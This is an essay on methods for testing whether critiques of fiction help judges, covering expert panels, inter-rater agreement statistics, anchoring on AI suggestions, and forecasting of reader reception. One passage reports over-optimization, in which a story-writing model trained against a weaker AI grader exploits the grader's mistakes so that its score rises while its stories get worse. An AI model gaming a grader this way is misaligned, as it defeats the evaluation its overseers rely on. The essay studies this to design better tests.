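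The experts should read alone. Prize juries often confer, but in a meeting one confident editor can win over the other nine, which leaves the tester with one opinion instead of ten. The experts should also read blind, without knowing who wrote a story or whether a person wrote it. In a test of critiques, they must not see the critiques either, because they could pick up the same mistakes from the critic as the judges do.

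Each expert either rates every story on a scale or chooses the better story in a pair. Ratings rank many stories after one reading of each, but they also reflect how generous each expert is. Choosing between two stories avoids that problem but doesn't record how much better the expert thought the chosen story was.

The tester then averages the ratings or takes a majority vote. Suppose each expert picks the better story in 65% of pairs, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among three experts will be right in 72% of pairs, among five in 76%, and among nine in 83%. Voting doesn't correct an error that the experts share. If all nine learned in similar workshops to distrust happy endings, they will all mark down a good story that ends happily.

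### The Consensual Assessment Technique

The psychologist Teresa Amabile set out the best-known procedure of this kind in 1982. Under her Consensual Assessment Technique, a work is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Amabile argued that experts in a field share a sense of what is creative even if they can't put it into words, so researchers don't need to define creativity for them. As Cseh and Jeffries summarize her rules, the judges should:

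- know the field from experience
- rate the works independently, without training or guidance
- compare each work with the others in the set, and not with the masterpieces of the field
- see the works in different random orders
- rate other qualities too, such as technical skill, when researchers use a task for the first time, to check that the creativity ratings measure something separate.

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) print the instructions they gave to people rating 205 very short science-fiction poems by students. The raters read all the poems twice, first sorting them into low, medium and high, then giving each a number from 1 to 6, with roughly the same number of poems at each level. They did not have to explain or defend any rating.

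Experts using this technique give only a number, which is convenient for them but limits what testers can learn about critiques. If assisted judges rank a story lower than the panel did, the tester can't tell whether the critique described a fault that isn't in the story or one that the panel noticed and forgave.

Agreement among the experts shows only that their ratings are reliable, though researchers usually report it as evidence that the technique has worked. Kaufman and colleagues point out that experts who agree could still be applying the wrong standards, misunderstanding the instructions or pursuing an agenda. The reason to trust the experts is the plausible assumption that people who know a field can judge work in it, and Kaufman and colleagues accept that later generations may revise the verdict.

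The technique also measures creativity, which is only part of what an editor looks for. A tester could keep the procedure and ask "how good is this story?" instead, but would then need to show that the new question works as well.

### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) took four headings from the psychologist E. Paul Torrance's tests of creative thinking and asked eight experts to propose ways of measuring each one in fiction. The experts included writing teachers, MFA students and a screenwriter. They worked first without a story, then refined their proposals using one from *The New Yorker*. The researchers merged the resulting 126 proposals into 14 yes-or-no tests.

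| Heading | What the expert decides |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Does the pacing suit the story? Do scenes and summary balance? Is the use of metaphor, idiom or allusion sophisticated? Does the story earn its ending? Do the parts form a satisfying whole? |
| Flexibility | Does the story offer several points of view, including convincing ones for unlikeable characters? Do inner life and outward action balance? Are its turns both surprising and fitting? |
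| Originality | Would an average reader come away with a new idea? Is the story free of clichés? Is its form original? |
| Elaboration | Is the world believable to the senses? Is each character complex enough? Does the story have meaning below the surface? |

The expert answers each question and justifies the answer in a few sentences. A story's score is the number of tests it passes.

Ten other experts applied the tests to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words, and three experts assessed each story. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and three language models wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The magazine's stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while the models' stories passed between 9% (ChatGPT) and 30% (Claude 1.3). All three models date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures don't show how well AI writes now.

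For testing critiques, the written reasons make this procedure more useful than a bare rating. If a critic objects to a story's ending, the tester can see whether the experts failed the story on its ending and whether they gave the same reason. The total score is harder to defend, because it gives all 14 tests equal weight. A plainly told story in a traditional form will probably lose points for allusion and for form, however good it is. The experts had also refined the tests on a *New Yorker* story, and all the human-written stories came from the same magazine, so a high score may partly measure resemblance to the magazine's fiction.

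### How the choice of panel changes the answer

Kaufman and colleagues had ten published poets and 106 students rate the science-fiction poems. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was only 0.22, so the students' ratings would explain less than 5% of the variation in the poets' ratings.

The gap between experts and novices isn't always so wide. Cseh and Jeffries cite one study in which the two groups' judgments were closer on short stories than on poems, and another in which students' film ratings correlated very highly with critics' ratings, although the critics gave lower marks.

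The most informative comparison for prose is *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, in which writers and AI models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. The 28 writers, nearly all with an MFA or studying for one, wrote 150 excerpts of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the imitated author and an outline of the content. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on books by 30 of the authors.

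Judges saw one human and one AI excerpt with the same content and chose the better-written one. They did not know that AI had written one of them. The expert judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from Britain and the United States. Three experts and five lay judges read each pair, and the majority decided.

| Pairs | Panel | Majority preferred the human excerpt | Majority preferred the AI excerpt |
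|---|---|---|---|
| Human and prompted AI (150 pairs) | Experts | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| | Lay judges | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| Human and fine-tuned AI (90 pairs) | Experts | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| | Lay judges | 31.1% | 68.9% |

On 150 pairs, the lay judges' 44% is too close to half to count as a preference. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran the same comparison with 516 general readers. These readers chose the prompted AI's excerpt as better written in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model, but had no preference when asked which excerpt was closer to the original author's style. On writing quality, then, lay readers lean slightly toward prompted AI prose, while experts prefer the human writing.

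Majority voting also makes the experts look more united than they were. The odds reported in the 2025 study imply that individual expert judgments favoured the human excerpt over the prompted AI's about 73% of the time, but after voting, the human excerpt won 82.7% of pairs. For fine-tuned AI, 58% of individual expert judgments favoured the AI excerpt.

If a critic's comments on the 150 prompted pairs led every judge to pick the human excerpt, the judges would be right 82.7% of the time measured against the expert panel, but only 44% of the time measured against the lay panel, which is worse than chance. The critiques and the judges' choices are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the tester's choice of panel.

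The judges' written reasons help explain the split. Lay judges mostly praised writing that was fluent, well organized or easy to follow, and they called passages moving or beautiful without saying why. One complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, although such sentences were characteristic of his style. Experts wrote more, 126 words on average against 79, and pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives and what an image added, and they marked down prose that explained too much.

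In one pair of excerpts, an expert preferred one because its eccentric narration, full of internet slang, made the character seem real. A lay judge found the same narration hard to follow and chose the other for its simple language. A critique that the narrator takes some getting used to would be true for both readers, but only the lay judge would hold it against the excerpt.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for such differences across five earlier studies, in which 101 readers had judged 1,471 short stories and synopses. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two texts that reader would score higher. The features that contributed most to the predictions made up that reader's profile.

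The researchers grouped similar profiles without using information about expertise and found two types. Surface-focused readers, mostly lay people, gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. Holistic readers, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to variety of theme, rhythm and rhetoric, and to the emotional course of the story. Literature students were spread across both types.

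Readers' preference for AI writing varied widely between studies. Business students preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons, while the experts who had applied the Torrance tests preferred it in 2%. But the students compared a small model's writing with that of ordinary writers, and the experts compared chatbots' writing with that of *New Yorker* authors, so part of the difference between the two types of reader may come from the texts. Only 13 of the 101 readers were critics or professional writers. The imitation experiment is better evidence that panels differ, because both panels judged the same pairs.

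The panel has to match the audience. MFA-trained writers are a reasonable standard for a critic that will advise a literary magazine. But Kaufman and colleagues point out that a film studio that wants to predict ticket sales may do better to ask ordinary filmgoers than traditional experts.

### A language model in the expert's place

Because experts are scarce, some researchers use a strong language model in their place. In Ye and Benton's short-story experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote the stories, and Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model from 2025, stood in for the expert. Opus discussed each story's merits at length and then scored it out of 100.

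Opus's scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If one story averages 6 points more than another over many gradings, a single grading of each will put them in the wrong order about one time in six. Averaging four gradings of each reduces that to about one in thirty. But if Opus consistently overrates lyrical endings, averaging won't correct that.

Ye and Benton tested how far a weaker, cheaper grader could replace the expert during training. They first trained the writer on Opus's scores, which rose by 39 points. This took on the order of 100,000 gradings, far more than a human panel could supply. They then trained it on scores from a weaker grader, Qwen3-8B itself, and used Opus only to check progress. Opus's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps, and the best version gained only about 3 points.

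Over-optimization occurs when a writer trained against a weaker grader keeps raising its score while its stories get worse by a stronger grader's standard. Early in training, the writer can raise its score by fixing faults that both graders recognize. Once those are gone, the easiest way to gain more points is to exploit the weaker grader's mistakes.

The weaker grader improved when Ye and Benton trained it on Opus's full written assessments and updated it as the stories changed. The writer then achieved about 80% of the 39-point gain, with up to 20 times fewer gradings from Opus. When the weaker grader learned from Opus's scores alone, over-optimization began within 200 steps of every update. If human experts' reasons are equally informative, a panel that writes them down will be far more useful for training a critic than one that only gives scores.

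Researchers can consult the stand-in as often as they like, so such an experiment can test how many expert readings a training scheme needs, when over-optimization starts, and whether written reasons help. But it can't show that the stories improved by human standards, because Opus's own scores are the only measure of improvement. A writer that learned to end every story lyrically would gain points, and the mistake would not show up in the results. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their stand-in is simpler than real expert preferences. They also had to stop training on Opus's scores early because the writer's output was losing its variety, which no grader can detect when reading one story at a time.

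To validate a language model as a stand-in for expert judges, researchers need experts to judge the same stories. When Chakrabarty and colleagues gave their 14 Torrance tests to three language models in 2023, none of the models' answers correlated positively with the experts'. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, had more success with a newer model, Qwen2.5-72B, on five of the tests. They left out one expert at a time and checked whether the model matched the remaining experts better than the one left out did, allowing a small margin. The model passed if it won more than half of these comparisons, and it passed on all five tests.

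That is a modest requirement, because the experts agreed only moderately with one another on most of these tests. The choice of stories made it easier still. The magazine's stories passed most tests and the AI stories failed most, so a model could predict many of the experts' answers just by telling the two sources apart. Such a model might do much worse on two human stories of similar quality. Passing a harder version would still show only that a model judges as the panel does, including the panel's errors. A model standing in for the panel may also share errors with an AI critic, as other pairs of language models do.

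### Shared training and AI style

Critics of expert panels object that experts mistake the fashions they were taught for quality. The imitation experiment gives this objection some support, because all 28 experts lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35, and nearly all had taken the same kind of degree programme. They had also written the human excerpts, so they were judging their colleagues' work against a machine's.

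Defenders can reply that Amabile's technique is meant to measure a shared standard, and that a panel with nothing in common would produce no verdict. That defense works if researchers say they measured the preferences of young MFA-trained American writers, not literary quality in general. They can also recruit several panels with different backgrounds and report each one's results separately. If a critique brings judges closer to the verdicts of crime editors, poets and librarians alike, one school's fashion is unlikely to explain the result. Comparing panels would still not reveal a fashion that the whole profession shares.

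Kaufman and colleagues suggest that teachers who regularly read beginners' poems may judge them better than award-winning poets do, so prestige may not be the best guide to choosing experts. For unpublished manuscripts, the equivalent experts would be editors who read submissions every week.

Another objection is that experts may recognize the style of AI-written stories and mark them down for their origin, even if nobody tells them who wrote each one. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon examined this with a program that detects AI text. It flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models and 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Among the excerpts from prompted models, experts were less likely to choose those with higher AI-detection scores. General readers showed no such pattern, and fine-tuning largely removed it among the experts.

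Prejudice would produce this pattern, but so would good judgment, since the features that give AI away may be real faults. Measured stylistic features, mainly cliché density, accounted for about 16% of the link between detection and the experts' choices. In later interviews, one writer said they had expected to be better at spotting AI text. But the researchers discussed only pairs that the AI had won, so the interviews don't show how often experts recognized its writing in the other pairs. Testers can avoid the problem by comparing human stories only with human stories, and AI stories only with AI stories.

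### The cost of reading

The most practical objection is the cost. If an expert takes six hours to read a 90,000-word novel, having ten experts read each of 100 novels would take 6,000 hours. If the same ten people read everything, each would read full time for 15 weeks. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $70 an hour when they developed the Torrance tests. At that rate, the reading alone would cost $420,000.

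Even with enough money, Amabile's technique would be hard to apply to novels, because it asks experts to compare each work with the rest of the set. They would finish the last novel more than three months after reading the first. Cseh and Jeffries found no study of how many works a judge can compare at once, and they suggest that long rating tasks tire judges and make their comparisons less reliable.

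A smaller panel takes less time but makes a less accurate standard. Three experts per novel would need 1,800 hours, compared with 5,400 for nine. If each expert is right in 65% of pairs and their errors are independent, cutting the panel from nine to three lowers its accuracy from 83% to 72%. A ten-point improvement in the judges' real accuracy would then appear as about four points with three experts, instead of about seven with nine.

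The expense is easier to justify if researchers reuse the verdicts. Once a panel has judged 100 novels, they can test any number of critics against the same verdicts. They would have to keep the verdicts private, since a model that had seen them in training could repeat them without reading the books.

Most researchers have saved time by using short texts instead. An excerpt of 325 words, the middle of the range in the imitation experiment, takes about 80 seconds to read, so ten experts could each read 100 of them in a total of 22 hours. But *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* acknowledges that passages of this length may not reflect plot, character development or structure. These take the longest to judge in a novel, and a judge with little time most needs a critique to describe them.

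## Agreement among judges

A tester who can't afford a panel can compare the judges with one another. Two groups read the same stories, one with critiques and one without, and the tester measures how often the members of each group agree with each other. If the group with critiques agrees more often, the tester attributes the difference to the critiques.

There is a reasonable argument for doing this. Two judges who err independently, and are each right with probability *a*, agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

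agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

If judges make errors independently, two judges who are each right 65% of the time agree on 54.5% of pairs, and two who are each right 75% of the time agree on 62.5%. A critique that points out a clue most hasty readers miss would therefore make judges both more accurate and more likely to agree. But judges who read the same critique may all make the same mistake, so their errors may not be independent.

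### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It includes agreement by chance, since two judges who chose between two verdicts by tossing coins would agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa removes the luck. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the formula as

κ = (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₐ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each judge handed out verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two judges decide whether the ending works in each of 100 stories. One says yes to 60 and the other to 50, and they agree on 70. By chance they would both say yes in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and both say no in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so *p*ₑ is 50%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

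A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Many researchers use the labels that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary. A version called Fleiss's kappa handles more than two judges.

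Ordinary kappa suits yes-or-no verdicts better than ratings. *Spoiler Alert* (2026), a study of tension in stories, avoids it because it treats a 4 against a 2 as no worse than a 4 against a 3. Krippendorff's alpha can count near misses as smaller disagreements. It also allows for several judges and missing ratings, which is useful when no judge has time to read every story. *CWF* (2026), which tests a system for writing popular science, defines it as

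α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, subtracted from 1. Like kappa, it is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the stories, as opposed to differences between judges and random error. Researchers calculate it either for one judge or for the average of a panel, and the panel's figure is always higher unless agreement is nil or complete. If one judge's ICC is ρ, the average of *k* judges has an ICC of

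*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three judges rated the organization of Korean essays. The ICC was 0.62 for a single judge and 0.83 for the average of the three. *CLIN* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.49 for the average of five people's creativity ratings of short Persian literary texts, which implies only about 0.16 for one person. A panel's average can be reliable even when its members disagree a great deal, so a reader who sees "ICC = 0.83" needs to know how many judges it describes.

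Measured agreement also depends on the choice of stories. In *Spoiler Alert*, five raters reached a very high alpha of 0.93 on the tension of six stories. But the researchers had chosen stories that ranged from very tense to very slack, and they warn that both alpha and the ICC rise when the items differ widely. The same raters would probably have agreed much less about six moderately tense stories.

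### When nearly every verdict is the same

Percent agreement can be high even when kappa is low. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A second scientist judged the same criticisms for 27 of the papers. The two scientists agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a human reviewer's criticism was correct, but kappa was only 0.12.

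This is because the scientists accepted nearly all the points. If both accepted points at the same rate, these figures imply that the rate was about 90%. Two people who accept 90% of points at random will agree about 83% of the time, so the scientists agreed barely more often than chance. When one of them rejected a point, the other rejected it only about one time in five.

Kim and colleagues preferred another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.81 for the same verdicts. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible answers, it sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, this can never exceed 50%. For these verdicts it is about 17%, compared with 83% for kappa.

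AC1 roughly indicates how often a second scientist would confirm the first one's verdict on a typical point. Kappa measures how well the scientists agree about which points are bad. They hardly agreed on which of the human reviewers' points were bad. They did better on criticisms written by AI, where percent agreement was only slightly higher (87.6%) but kappa was 0.47. When one scientist rejected an AI reviewer's point, the other also rejected it a little more than half the time. AC1, at 0.84, barely reflects this difference between human and AI reviewers' points.

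AC1 can also make worthless verdicts look good. Suppose two editors each reject 95% of submissions at random. They agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa is correctly 0, but AC1 is 0.90. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing AC1 with kappa or applying Landis and Koch's labels to it, although Kim and colleagues call their 0.81 "almost perfect".

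Testers can mostly avoid the problem by asking judges to choose between two stories and randomizing which comes first. Each position then wins about half the time, so kappa and AC1 both estimate chance agreement at about 50% and give nearly the same value. If the test has to use a question where one answer is much more common, as when editors accept one manuscript in fifty, the tester should publish the full count of yes and no answers alongside any statistic.

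### How far readers agree about fiction

In StoryFeedback, the dataset of deliberately damaged short stories, agreement varied with the question. For each question, Rashkin and colleagues report average similarity, which measures how close two annotators' answers were, and alpha, which also corrects for agreement expected by chance.

| What the annotators decided | Average similarity | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
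| Is the feedback praise or suggestions? | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Is the suggestion specific to this story? | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Is the model's output feedback at all? | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Would the suggestion improve the story? | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Would it fix the story's biggest problem? | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Is the story perfect, as the model said? | 0.58 | 0.15 |

Annotators gave very similar answers about whether the output was feedback, but alpha was only 0.49, probably because nearly all of it was feedback. In the other rows, people agree about what a piece of feedback says, agree less about whether it would help, and agree least about whether a story needs any work. Even on stories of about sixty words, people often disagree about what the biggest problem is.

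Experts using the Torrance-based tests of creative writing agreed somewhat more. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.41 over the 14 tests. Kappa ranged from 0.27, for whether the parts form a coherent whole and whether scenes and summary balance, to 0.66, for whether the theme is original and whether the story has meaning below the surface. The experts' counts of how many tests each story passed correlated at 0.69.

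Most of this agreement could come from the wide gap between the *New Yorker* stories and those by 2023 language models. Suppose the experts agreed only on how often stories from each source deserve to pass each test, and otherwise answered at random. The published pass rates would then produce an average kappa of about 0.40, almost exactly what the researchers found. The experts could clearly tell *New Yorker* stories from the models' stories, but the figures give very little evidence about whether they would agree on which of two *New Yorker* stories is better.

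When the stories are closer in quality, agreement can nearly disappear. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology, chosen from 70 applicants, compared 60 pairs of stories by recent AI models. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a task at length before answering, and the other from a model without that training. Alpha was 0.07. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 37%. After checking how carefully the students had worked, the researchers concluded that the disagreement came mostly from real differences in taste. In an earlier study using the same scale, the stories differed more in quality, and readers' average ratings were moderately reliable, with an ICC of 0.60.

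The researchers also had an AI judge score the stories. It preferred the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs, while the readers gave that model 55.2% of their votes. All five configurations of the judge showed the same strong preference. That preference partly tracked sentence length, yet a test that measured good judgment by agreement would rank these AI judges far above the readers.

People can also agree on concepts that one language model struggles to convey to another. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 1,200 concepts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. People showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled to convey.

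Researchers may be tempted to drop a question when judges disagree on it. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, asked three annotators to compare sets of very short stories from two AI systems. On the 14 prompts that all three judged, agreement (kappa) was 0.72 for creativity, 0.42 for diversity and −0.17 for quality. Sahu and colleagues left quality out of the human comparison and scored it automatically instead. This was a cautious decision, since figures from only 14 prompts are imprecise. But if researchers routinely keep only the questions people agree on, they will not test whether critiques help people judge how good a story is.

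### Shared and private taste

How much judges should agree depends on how much of a verdict comes from the story rather than the reader. In Rosenbusch and Korthals' Goodreads data, differences between books accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in star ratings. That share is the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reader, so two people's ratings of the same book would correlate at only about 0.035. When one reader gave a book one star, there was about a 50% chance that another gave it five.

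Rosenbusch and Korthals tested whether careless ratings were obscuring shared judgment, but the book's share was still only 4.1% among people's written reviews. They also tested whether people were rating genres they don't understand, but the share was 3.9% among readers who had already liked at least two books of the same genre. It rose much only among practised reviewers, to 7.7%.

Under the formula for panels, an average rating needs about 110 ordinary readers or about 48 practised reviewers to reach an ICC of 0.8, a common standard for good reliability. If ratings follow a bell curve, the shares also suggest that two ordinary readers would agree on the better of two random books about 52% of the time, and two practised reviewers about 53%. Agreement should be higher in a study that mixes good stories with bad ones. But if judges of evenly matched stories agree 80% of the time after reading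 a critique, the critique has probably produced most of that agreement.

About two-thirds of the variation in Goodreads ratings came neither from the book nor from the reader's general generosity. This remainder mixes private taste with temporary error. A reader who can't stand present-tense narration will mark it down every time, while one who was tired might rate the same book higher next week. A good critique should reduce the error without changing private taste. Most people rate a book only once, so a tester can't separate the two using Goodreads ratings. The tester could instead ask judges to rejudge some of the stories a few weeks later without the critique. However, judges who remember the critique will look more consistent than they are.

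Readers also differ in what they notice. Rosenbusch and Korthals used GPT-4o to record whether each of 26,699 reviews of fiction mentioned topics such as boredom, confusion, the characters or the author's style. A reviewer's other reviews predicted these topics better than other people's reviews of the same book did. They suspect that readers use different criteria, not just different weightings of the same criteria. Italo Calvino's experimental novel *If on a winter's night a traveler* was an exception. Nearly all of its latest reviews called it confusing or challenging, although some reviewers enjoyed that. A critique could therefore be right that readers find the novel confusing without settling whether they should like it.

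A critique gives every judge the same list of things to notice, and even a neutral list can change verdicts. Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, had 115 people each read one of 12 AI-written stories of about 400 words. The readers rated the story's creativity from 1 to 7, answered eleven questions about qualities such as plot, vocabulary and emotional effect, and then rated its creativity again. Stories in a cold, clinical style gained 0.30 points on average, and melancholic ones lost 0.21. Emotional effect was the best predictor of the creativity ratings before the questions, but novelty was the best predictor afterwards.

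Sathya and colleagues report that reflection changed how much readers agreed as well as how they rated the stories, but their evidence on agreement is weaker. They measured agreement by the spread of each story's ratings, with only 8 to 11 readers per story. Stories with high averages had a narrower spread than middling stories, both before reflection (correlation −0.71) and after it (−0.74). Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because a story can average close to 7 only if nearly everyone rates it highly. They are still right that a story can average 4.5 because some people loved it and others disliked it. A tester who sees only the average could mistake a divisive story for a mediocre one.

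### Judges who copy the same critique

Suppose a critic tosses a coin for each pair of stories and writes a persuasive page in favour of whichever story wins the toss. Each judge independently follows the critique 90% of the time and otherwise picks the other story. Two judges both follow it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and both go against it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

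Landis and Koch call that level of agreement "substantial". But the verdicts contain no information about the stories, and the judges are right half the time. Someone who assumed the judges' errors were independent would infer from their 82% agreement that they were right 90% of the time.

People do copy suggestions to this extent in some tasks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment in which 410 online workers made over 7,000 annotations. The workers read short excerpts from community conversations, most of them about vaccine decisions in New York, and marked which themes came up, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, shown as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

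Among workers who saw no suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. Among workers who saw the suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on the format. All five workers chose a suggested label 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the form highlighted it. Workers who were told that the suggestions came from AI still followed them.

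Workers with suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better than workers without them. They were no faster, and they failed about as many of the questions that checked basic understanding, so inattention probably doesn't explain the copying. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings. Basing vaccine decisions on data went from a rare motive in the unassisted labels (4 excerpts) to one of the most common in the labels made with suggestions (19 excerpts).

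Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels as an answer key for GPT-4. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4's answers were the same both times, but it scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama, the other model they tested, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. So an expert panel shouldn't see the critiques before it judges the stories.

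The workers may have changed their labels because the model was right, and some of the unassisted workers must have missed themes that were there. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that more agreement is good only if the model's labels are better than people's, which is hard to verify when the task is subjective. Editors might resist a critique more than these workers resisted suggestions, because the workers were not experts and a label is quicker to accept than an argument about a story, but this would need to be tested.

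### Telling help from copying

One remedy is to give each judge a different critique of the same stories. If the critics in the coin example toss separate coins, two judges agree only 50% of the time, and the false agreement disappears. If judges still agree after reading different critiques, their agreement is more likely to come from the stories.

The critiques must differ in substance, though. Suppose two critics choose by coin flip, but their coins are linked so that they favour the same story in 80% of pairs. Judges who each follow their own critic 90% of the time will then agree on 69% of pairs, a kappa of 0.38, even though the critics' verdicts contain no information. Kim and colleagues compared reviewers of the same scientific paper, including three AI models from three companies. A point from one AI reviewer matched a point from another about 21% of the time, against about 3% for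 two human reviewers. Critiques by several human editors would therefore make a stronger test than critiques by several models, at least until someone measures how much AI critics of fiction overlap.

Testers can also have judges record a verdict before they see the critique. This preserves each judge's initial opinion and shows who changed their mind, and in which direction. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label statements by what they reveal about the speaker, does this to keep its annotators from anchoring on a model's answer. The model was still useful afterwards because it caught some examples the annotators had missed. With fiction, though, each judge must first read the whole story unaided, so this design can't test a critique meant to save reading time. A judge who has committed to a verdict may also defend it against a sound criticism.

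Comparing assisted judges with judges who saw no critique solves more of the problem. The tester should measure how often the two groups agree with each other, as well as how often judges within each group agree. In the table, unassisted judges are right in 65% of pairs. The helpful critique raises that to 75% and leaves the judges' errors independent, while the coin-toss critique works as before.

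| Critique | Two unassisted judges agree | Two assisted judges agree | An assisted and an unassisted judge agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 54.5% | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| Coin toss, same critique for all | 54.5% | 82% | 50% |
| Coin toss, separate critiques | 54.5% | 50% | 50% |

Agreement within the assisted group is highest for the useless critique. Agreement between assisted and unassisted judges, shown in the last column, is a better signal because the helpful critique raises it and the coin toss lowers it. But the increase is only three points, from 54.5% to 57.5%. With the usual settings, a study would need more than 4,000 independent comparisons in each group to detect it. Pairing every assisted judge with every unassisted one quickly produces many comparisons, but they are not independent because each judge appears in many of them. Statistical models that estimate judges' accuracy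 from patterns of agreement make better use of the data but still need assumptions about which errors are independent.

A good critique can also lower agreement. Suppose a critique says that a novel is slow and meditative and that its mystery is never solved. Thriller readers who might otherwise have judged it favorably now reject it, while readers of literary fiction become more interested. Both groups are closer to the verdicts they would reach after reading the whole book, but they agree less with each other. Testers who expect judges to apply different standards should therefore group them by taste before the experiment and measure agreement within each group.

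None of these comparisons can detect a bias that the critic shares with unassisted readers. If both overrate surprise endings, agreement will rise among assisted judges and between assisted and unassisted judges, even when each assisted judge reads a different critique.

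## Later reception by readers

A tester can also compare judges' predictions with how readers later receive the stories. Judges read each story before publication, with or without a critique, and predict its reception. If the judges with critiques predict better, the critiques gave them information that holds outside the experiment. Editors make the same kind of forecast when they buy a manuscript.

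### Judging as forecasting

In the simplest version, judges choose which of two unpublished stories readers will prefer. The tester records the choices and, once readers' preferences are known, counts how many were right.

Judges can also give a probability, which shows whether a critique has made them too sure of themselves. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For example, judges without critiques who are right 65% of the time and say they are 65% sure would score about 0.23. Judges with critiques who are right 68% of the time but say they are 90% sure would score about 0.27, which is worse than always saying 50%. Such overconfidence is a real risk, since the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study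 grew surer of GPT-4's answers even when those were wrong.

The wording of the question matters too. Judges asked "Which story is better?" give their own verdict, while those asked "Which will readers prefer?" can set aside a personal dislike of romance. A critique might help with the second question by describing the market rather than the story, such as by mentioning that enemies-to-lovers plots are in fashion. Testers who care about judgment should ask both questions and score them separately.

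If the tester collects critiques and verdicts before a book is published, the book's later reception can't influence them. Using old books would avoid the wait, since their reception is already on record. But a language model asked to critique *Ulysses* was probably trained on a great deal of commentary about it, and the judge can learn the book's reputation from the critique.

The wait depends on the measure. The times below are rough.

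| Measure | What it mostly records | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on a story website | Readers liked the story enough to click | Days |
| Average star rating | How satisfied the people who rated it were | Months |
| Number of ratings | How many people read it and cared to say so | Months to years |
| Rereading | Whether the book rewards a second visit | Years |
| Library holdings, translations | Demand, filtered by librarians and publishers | Years |
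| Place in syllabi and anthologies | What teachers and editors think students should read | Decades |

Rereading may be the best sign that a book has lasting value, but websites rarely record it, so a tester would have to ask the same readers again later. Average ratings are easy to get but are reliable only with many readers. Based on the Goodreads figures for ordinary readers, an average of 20 ratings has a reliability of only about 0.42, where 1 is perfect, so a little-read novel's average rating is a poor standard for testing any judge.

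### Votes on Reddit

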